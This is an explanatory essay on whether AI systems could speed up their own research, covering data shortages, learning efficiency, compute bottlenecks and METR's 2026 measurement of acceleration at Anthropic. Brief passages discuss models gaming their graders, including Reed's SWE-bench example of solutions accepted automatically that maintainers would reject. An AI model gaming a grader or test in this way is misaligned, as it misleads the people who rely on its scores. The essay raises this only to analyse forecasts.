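Progress is also uneven. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. A developer can check a proof quickly, but may not be able to wait for the value of a new concept to emerge before deciding whether to train on it. In June 2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

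Greenblatt said AI systems already find modest new ways of thinking about a problem. He sees the founding of group theory, which he called one of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, as different in degree rather than in kind. He expects models to keep progressing towards ideas of that significance.

Patel answers that AI research needs less of this ability than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Greenblatt adds that partial success is easier to see in AI research. A mathematician may not know whether a proof is nearly finished, but a researcher who wants to halve training time can tell when a change has achieved a quarter of that saving. Separate improvements also tend to work together, so a system can accumulate many small ones.

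As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many of the ideas were already available. AI systems that very persistently combine known ideas would be well suited to such discoveries. But the path to a discovery is much easier to trace afterward, and researchers in 2015 also had many other ideas that led nowhere.

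### Fields without proofs

Success in mathematics is most likely to carry over to fields where a model can check its results and try again many times. Patel noticed in June 2026 that AI systems were improving more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He thought one reason was that a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a program, whereas Amazon would block that many from practising on its checkout page.

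| Task | Can a computer check the result? | Can a model retry from the same starting point? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up a small training run | Yes | Yes |
| Ordering from a shop's website | Yes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Choosing the design of the largest training run | After weeks or months | A few times |
| Winning an election | After months or years | No |

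AI research includes tasks from several rows of this table. Greenblatt describes a task in which a developer hides a subtle bug in a training program and rewards a model for finding it. AI systems could build and grade large numbers of such tasks. He expects more trouble with decisions about the largest experiments, because companies can run only a few of them. Developers could do more of their research on smaller models, which would allow more attempts, but the finished models would be less capable than larger ones.

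General progress is also hard to measure. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game. Replying to Wu and other critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested several tests that don't depend on any particular kind of AI, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen and whether a system that has read only texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity.

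*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites evidence of the problem she describes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. The programs' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted. An AI company can ask those maintainers to judge solutions, but for a skill such as governing a country, it would have only the test.

Greenblatt is more hopeful about such fields. He finds it hard to name any field, even one where models' work is hard to check, in which they haven't improved a great deal since GPT-4. This shows that practice on checkable tasks, together with whatever other data the companies used, has helped elsewhere. But in most of these fields the models are still worse than the best people, so their improvement is little evidence of how they would surpass those people.

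### Whether the delays would stop acceleration

Davidson's central claim is that losing human data would slow each step of progress without changing whether each step is faster than the last. Suppose that without any data problem, three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before, because better AI researchers make the next improvement sooner. The table compares a constant slowdown with one that grows.

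| Handicap from data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 36 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 54 |
| None at first, then growing by half at each step | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | None |

A constant handicap preserves the acceleration, as Davidson says. With the growing handicap, the steps never get any shorter. In general, if each step would otherwise take r times as long as the previous one, and the handicap multiplies by g each time, then progress accelerates only if

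r × g < 1

In the last row, r is 2/3 and g is 1.5, so their product is exactly 1.

It could be hard to tell early on which case applies, because the first three steps take 38 months with the constant handicap and 36 with the growing one. Even a constant handicap would hide the acceleration at first. The step before these three would have taken 18 months at the old rate, so if the handicap began right after it, the next step would also take 18 months.

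Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human data. That doesn't show that replacing the missing data takes the same effort at every step. Checking could become harder as tasks grow longer and people find the results harder to understand. New methods could also move further from anything in human writing. But each generation of models should be better at constructing data and may learn from fewer examples, which would shrink the handicap.

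Davidson also considers a more favourable possibility. Data may have been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, in which case the past rate of progress already includes that slowdown. If the difficulty stops growing once data passes the ceiling, progress would accelerate more than the old trend suggests. Davidson thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, because constructing data is a different kind of work from extracting it.

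He would be surprised if these problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a personal judgement because nobody has measured the handicap. A steady 50% handicap would stay within that twofold limit, but the growing handicap in the table would exceed it by the sixth step, when the total would be 72 months instead of about 33.

A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought thought that progress might not accelerate at all until AI systems could learn from about as little data as people do, because researchers need good judgement about what to try next, and in a fast-moving field they have to update that judgement from a few recent results.

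### How much less data people need

According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, a person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Training on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as many as a person takes in by adulthood, and training on 200 trillion uses a million times as many. Dwarkesh Patel also notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to make robots good at complex, open-ended tasks.

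These comparisons are not entirely fair, because an adult learning a new skill already has years of experience with the world. Patel discusses three explanations of this kind and thinks none of them fully explains the gap.

Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have given humans good settings and goals for learning than the kind of knowledge a model gets from pretraining. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes.

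People also take in perhaps tens or hundreds of billions of tokens through their senses by adulthood. But people who are blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent.

The remaining explanation is size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, perhaps 20 times as many as a leading model has parameters, and larger models do learn more from the same data. To see how much this could help, Patel used a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022:

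loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A and B are constants. The second term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the loss that comes from having too little data. When a developer divides compute between them in the best way, the size term is about 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could become 1.82 times as large without raising the total loss. The amount of data could then fall by a factor of

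1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, a tiny part of a gap of 50,000 or more, so models of the current kind can't match people just by getting larger. But the formula describes only one way of training, and a different learning method could have a very different curve.

Models can also use compute to make up for missing data. After two hours of play each, the AI system EfficientZero would probably beat a human beginner at an Atari game. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens more in its own simulation. Patel describes a similar process, which he calls "dreaming", where future language models would build practice environments from what they had seen on the job. He considers this speculative, because the whole world is much harder to simulate than a game.

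Language models already learn quickly from material in their context, the text they can refer to while working, but this takes up far more memory than training does. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores about 35 million times as much information per token of context as per token of training data. Moving the lessons into the model's parameters saves that memory. However, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese summary by 张 of a discussion that Patel hosted, reports a warning from Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten that a model starts to lose abilities it learned earlier after hundreds of small updates from demonstrations or distillation. Updates from reinforcement learning preserve more of those abilities but add little new knowledge.

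Davidson expects some combination of better training, better use of context, synthetic data and entirely new approaches to reach human efficiency during a software intelligence explosion. Humans are proof that such efficiency is possible, but we can't infer from them how many experiments it would take to achieve it in a machine.

### Whether a better learning method would transfer

An efficient learning method is most valuable if it works outside the field where AI systems developed it. Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well, although trained networks don't. This argument is strong, within its limits. In November 2026, Patel added the example of reasoning models, which developers first built to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems. The same training method now helps in many other fields.

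Unlike evolution, AI companies could also deliberately search for methods that transfer to new tasks. Davidson suggests developing a method on mathematics and code, then testing it on the game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. The company would keep only methods that worked across these very different tasks. Greenblatt imagines a related approach, in which a model practises in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out the situation as it goes. An AI system could then start work at the chipmaker TSMC without knowing the job and learn it there.

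The first of Tom Reed's two main objections is that greater efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. A model that needs a thousand times fewer examples still needs some. For most jobs, he argues, the written record describes the work but doesn't contain it, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is a major exception, because the code is the work. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

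He also objects that researchers searching for a better learning method can't tell which of two is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Some of those problems can't be reproduced inside a data centre, because they depend on what millions of people will buy or whom they will vote for, and people often don't know that themselves until they have to choose. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed hold a similar view. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

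As Reed points out, missing data limits what an isolated AI system could know, but learning from fewer examples would still be valuable. A company may never collect enough data for a system that needs a million examples of a job, whereas a system that learns like a new employee could start work and improve within months. Davidson accepts that some real data is necessary. The objection about testing is harder to answer. Success on several unfamiliar digital tasks would be good evidence that a method is general, but those tasks all have rules that a computer can run. Nobody yet knows how well success on them predicts performance on tasks that depend on other people's unpredictable choices.

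### Patel's change of mind

Patel's views changed considerably during 2026, so the date of a quotation matters. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was moderately pessimistic about the short term. He argued that training skills into models one at a time would make little sense if AI companies were close to a system that learned like a person. In June 2026, he wrote that models needed enormous amounts of expert data in every field, and left open whether AI systems without human-level efficiency could do the research needed to achieve it.

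When he interviewed Greenblatt that summer, he said he had been sceptical of very rapid self-improvement but thought Greenblatt had made a good case for it. On 13 November 2026, he announced that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His major reasons included the speed of progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up work at the leading companies.

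Patel still thinks the data problem is real. In his replies to critics on 24 November, he said that current models still lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. He now expects narrow systems that are excellent at AI research to solve the data problem by finding better learning methods, even though these systems learn inefficiently themselves. He also thinks that most improvements in pretraining data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without experts in other fields.

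Others doubt that narrow systems can take this last step. Reed told Transformer that even very good automated researchers would probably be less good at inventing new paradigms. O'Neill warned that progress might stall if current methods reached their limits and existing AI systems couldn't invent new ones. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years and to make experiments far easier, but not to produce models that are dramatically different in nature.

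The success in mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, because a learning method that needs far less data might come from combining known ideas or might require a new concept. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%.

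## How data production compares with other limits on AI research

Most AI research, including work on learning methods that need less data, requires experiments that take chips and time. If data became much easier to produce, developers would still have to wait for experiments to run and for the final model to train. The benefit of faster data production therefore depends on how much of the current waiting is for data, and no AI company has published that figure.

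### Labour, compute and elapsed time

Labour limits some of the work, such as writing code, revising a curation script or drafting tasks for an RL environment. AI systems can do this faster than people, and a developer can run many copies of them. Compute limits other work, including experiments, text generation and attempts at RL tasks. A developer with more chips can do more of it at once. Adding chips or AI workers doesn't shorten the remaining work, such as a long training run, an expert's careful review or a trial in a laboratory.

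More compute doesn't always save time. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, and each test takes a day on a tenth of its chips. The team can finish all 20 tests in two days, or in one day with twice as many chips. But if each idea depends on the result of the previous test, the tests take 20 days, and extra chips help only if they make each test shorter.

Extra chips can shorten a training run only so much. Training happens in steps, and each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Chips can share the work within a step, but they have to exchange results, so at some point adding more barely helps.

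| Work | What AI labour speeds up | What more chips speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text | Writing and revising filters | Filtering and test runs | Negotiating access to private text |
| Machine-written text | Writing instructions and pipelines | Generating and checking text | Test runs that depend on earlier ones |
| RL environments | Drafting tasks and graders | Attempts at the tasks | Human review and very long attempts |
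| Expert data | Recruiting, drafting and routine checks | Very little | Experts' own work, repeated rounds |
| Physical data | Planning and analysis | Simulation | The events themselves |
| Small experiments | Coding and analysis | Running many at once | Minutes or hours per run |
| Large experiments | Setup and monitoring | Running a few more at once | Days or weeks per run |
| Final training run | Setup and fixing crashes | Each step, up to a point | Weeks or months |

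Producing text and most RL environments is a lot like running small experiments. AI systems can take over much of the labour, and the developer then needs chips. Collecting physical data is more like a final training run, because most of the time is spent waiting for something to finish.

Developers also have to run experiments to find out whether this data helps. If AI agents produce ten candidate datasets a week and the developer has enough chips to test three, the other seven have to wait. Producing twenty a week would give the developer more to choose from but also make the queue longer.

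### What researchers expected from 900 times more labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers considered what would happen if 30 AI copies suddenly replaced each employee at their company. Each copy would have that employee's skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much cognitive labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and the compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

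The interviewers asked each researcher how much faster a past project would have gone, and then how much faster AI as a whole would progress.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
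| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years' progress in about 4 months, 10 years' in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises the answers as speedups of 2 to 20 times, although the lowest answer, three years' progress in two, is a speedup of only 1.5 times. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 times over the first three years' worth of progress to about 3 times over ten years' worth, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to rise. One interviewee thought returns would diminish after the company had used up the easy improvements, and another thought the extra labour would help produce a new paradigm as important as the transformer.

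Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't bring an enormous speedup. The others saw ways to learn more from the same compute, such as stopping failed experiments early, but they disagreed widely about how much these would help. One researcher thought that experiments without bugs would take about 5% less time, while two others expected them to go 2 to 5 times faster.

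Some researchers expected AI to speed up small experiments the most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some methods work only at a large scale. For example, one researcher said that training on people's preferences may not improve GPT-2, even though it works with GPT-3. Data selection has a similar problem. In the AutoData experiment, the filters that an AI agent wrote lost their advantage when the models got larger.

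The researchers also expected more and better synthetic data. One thought it would be best to organise most of the AI workers into a bureaucracy more capable than any single model, give it scientific problems, and train the next model on its output. Another pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need real-world measurements, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the available labour. This researcher would use the labour to build laboratories that give faster feedback.

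Only researcher 2 gave a figure for data, guessing that better curation could bring a twofold speedup. The researcher guessed the same for changes to the architecture, changes to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), and doing more of the calculation at lower precision. The company would still need compute to test all four improvements.

These are rough guesses from five people the interviewers knew professionally. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. In March 2024, companies had no coding agents that could build RL environments by the hundred thousand, so the answers are weak evidence about data produced that way.

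A formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed leads to a similar range:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its normal level. If researchers work 30 times as fast with the same compute, research goes about 6.5 times as fast. The 30 copies of each researcher would speed it up further, but they would also duplicate and delay one another's work. If they were as useful as another thirtyfold increase in speed, the formula would give a 42-fold speedup, twice the highest estimate from the interviews. The exponents are rough, but in any formula of this kind, a large increase in labour produces a much smaller increase in progress.

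### How data and experiments share chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. According to Epoch AI, other AI labs also spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

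The share that went to data is unknown. Epoch AI calculated the other $4.5 billion by subtracting its own estimates of what each released model cost to train from OpenAI's reported total compute spending. This method can't separate the cost of generating text from the cost of experiments.

Even a company's own records might not show clearly how much compute goes to data production. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it writes itself, so an accountant could reasonably record the compute for its attempts as either data generation or training. If the run tests a new grader, the accountant could also record that compute as an experiment.

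AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is the source of a commonly used figure for data. It projects that the leading AI company will eventually use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic training data, 35% for research experiments, and only 5–10% to run its AI researchers. These are shares of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the breakdown for OpenAI.

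OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If 20% of that goes to synthetic data, as forecast, the data would cost about $10 billion, roughly what the whole industry spent on training data from people in 2025.

Text generation and experiments use the same chips, so more of one can mean less of the other. Suppose a company that divides its compute as in the forecast doubles its synthetic data by taking chips from experiments. Data's share of compute rises from 20% to 40% and experiments' share falls from 35% to 15%, so a set of experiments that took 30 days now takes 70. The extra data would have to be very good to make up for the delay.

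Conversely, if the company finds a way to generate the same data with half the compute, it can raise the share for experiments from 35% to 45% and finish the 30 days of experiments in about 23. This is realistic, since the small model that wrote the FinePhrase dataset produced about 30 times as many tokens per chip-hour as the much larger model used for an earlier dataset. More efficient generation can therefore speed up research even when the developer already has enough data.

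### A 100-day development cycle

An invented example shows how labour, compute and elapsed time combine. Suppose a developer needs 100 days to produce an improved model:

- 40 days to prepare the data
- 40 days for experiments, of which 10 are for setting them up and 30 for running them
- 20 days for the final training run

AI systems then make the data work 5 times faster and the setup 10 times faster. The data takes 8 days and the setup takes 1, while the running time and the final training stay the same:

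8 + 1 + 30 + 20 = 59 days

The cycle is 1.7 times faster. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Change | Days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Setup 10 times faster | 91 | 1.1 |
| Data work 5 times faster | 68 | 1.5 |
| Both | 59 | 1.7 |
| Both, and data becomes free and instant | 51 | Just under 2 |
| Both, and experiments run in half the time | 44 | 2.3 |
| Both, but 15 of the data days were spent waiting for test runs | 71 | 1.4 |

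Making data work five times faster saves 32 of its 40 days, far more than the faster setup saves. But further improvement can save at most the remaining 8 days, while halving the experiments' running time saves 15. At that point, the developer would do better to buy more chips or design shorter experiments.

The last row is probably closer to real projects, because preparing data includes test runs that coding agents can't shorten. If test runs take 15 of the 40 days, the fivefold speedup applies only to the other 25. The data work then takes 20 days instead of 8. This still achieves more than half of the expected saving, but it makes the whole cycle only 1.4 times faster.

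The speedup also depends on how much of the data work overlaps with training. If the developer always prepared half the data while the previous model was training, each cycle would take 80 days. With AI, all the data work would fit into the previous model's training run, and the cycle would take 51 days, a 1.6-fold speedup. Producing the data instantly would not shorten the cycle further.

Some projects spend much more of their time on data. A model for a new profession might need 70 days to collect expert data, 20 for experiments (5 for setup and 15 for running), and 10 for training. But AI speeds up the collection of expert data much less than it speeds up curation or text generation. If it makes the data work twice as fast and the setup ten times as fast, the cycle takes 60.5 days, which is again about 1.7 times faster. Here, though, data is still the largest delay. If the data work took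 no time, the project would be almost 4 times faster than it was without AI.

A developer may also prefer to keep the 100-day schedule and spend the 41 days it saves on more experiments. It then won't release models any sooner, but each one may be a larger improvement. A measure of progress therefore has to include what the models can do as well as how often developers release them.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

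The best available measurement of this kind comes from METR, an evaluation organisation whose staff worked at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

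Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3. All the estimates concern tasks with clear answers, for which developers can also most easily produce data.

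*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, AI contributed 80% of the increase, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

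In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well, and that accounting for this compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour has to become 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research if research compute grows at its usual rate, but only twice as productive if research compute also doubles relative to that usual growth. Tadepalli's argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute. And if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused that part of the acceleration.

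Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a much higher estimate for labour, a speedup of perhaps 10 times. Capabilities depend on both training compute and software, and only software has sped up. If each had supplied half of past progress, software would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has changed, labour must have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because researchers find the easy improvements first. The estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

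These estimates suggest that a shortage of compute for experiments is already limiting much of the benefit of faster labour, but not that progress is about to stall. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This suggests that developers aren't yet struggling to get the data they need. But a year is too short to rule out a later shortage, and Davidson argues that a data shortage could slow each step without stopping the acceleration.

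METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the statement that there are no obvious bottlenecks.

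METR received some data on separate parts of the process. Its description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and the training compute for each. But the public version gives no figures for how much individual training stages have sped up, and none for data production.

### From more code to more research

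Anthropic's own figures show how much labour AI can take over. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code per engineer rose eightfold, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

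Much of this code can help produce data, since filters, graders and RL environments are all software. But Anthropic doesn't report how much of the code was for data, or whether its data pipelines became eight times as productive.

Anthropic has also found that faster coding creates new delays, because people now have more code to review than they can easily handle. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change, and the company calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Because it would have missed the rest, the company can't yet drop human review. Builders of RL environments face a similar problem when agents produce tasks faster than people can check them.

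In one experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring criteria, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The agents were very good at using a grader that people had built, which is a different skill from deciding what a grader should measure.

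Choosing the right experiment matters more when chips are scarce, and AI is getting better at it. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and asked its models what to do next. Another model, which could see how each session had turned out, judged the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

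Kwa's square-root estimate, that eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much output per researcher, changes little with how much code depends on other work. If it depends heavily, researchers have little use for extra code and spend less time writing it. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast, which leaves them much more time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, researchers code nearly all day. That almost doubles their coding time, so they only need to write about four times as much per hour.

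Kwa considers code quality a more serious problem for the estimate. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. At the middle estimate of 1.83, eight times as many lines would contain only 4.4 times as much working code. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code could be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code.

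The table puts these three cases through Kwa's simplest model and then through Greenblatt's formula, with research compute unchanged.

| Assumption about the extra code | Useful code | Output per researcher | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

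An eightfold increase in code might therefore make research only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. These figures cover only help with coding, but AI systems also analyse results and suggest experiments. The systems also improved between the second quarter, when Anthropic counted the code, and October, when METR finished its assessment. These two factors may be why Cotra's estimate for labour is so much higher than Kwa's, though Tadepalli's point about research compute could also explain part of the difference.

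People who use AI report a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work 3 times faster, but median estimates of the increase in its value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Data production probably has the same gap. A team that builds RL environments three times as fast may add tasks it would previously have considered not worth building, and these will usually improve a model less than the first tasks did.

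### Evidence about data production alone

No published evidence isolates the effect of faster data production on AI research. METR measured the combined effect of everything Anthropic does, Anthropic counted code, and the only figure for data in Forethought's interviews is one researcher's guess. DeepSeek credited better synthetic data and environments with nearly all of its latest post-training gains, but a company can get better data without producing it any faster.

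The overall acceleration does allow a rough inference. Suppose better data accounted for 60% of past software progress, as it might if Beren Millidge is right that data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Suppose also that software now improves 2.5 times as fast, in the middle of Cotra's range. If data were still improving at its old rate, everything else would have to improve 4.75 times as fast to make up the difference:

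0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4.75 = 2.5

It seems more likely that data has sped up too. But if data accounted for only 20% of past progress, the rest would need to speed up by a factor of less than 2.9, and Anthropic could have reached its current pace without data speeding up. The inference therefore depends on data's share of past progress, which researchers still disagree about.

Developers could directly compare the time they spend producing data with the time they spend testing it. For each dataset, a company could record when a team requested it, when the team received a usable version, and when test runs showed whether it improved a model. It could then compare similar datasets from 2024 and 2026. If delivery time had fallen from 40 days to 8 and the wait for test results had grown from 10 days to 30, data production would be five times as fast, but the whole process would be only about 1.3 times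 as fast, taking 38 days instead of 50.
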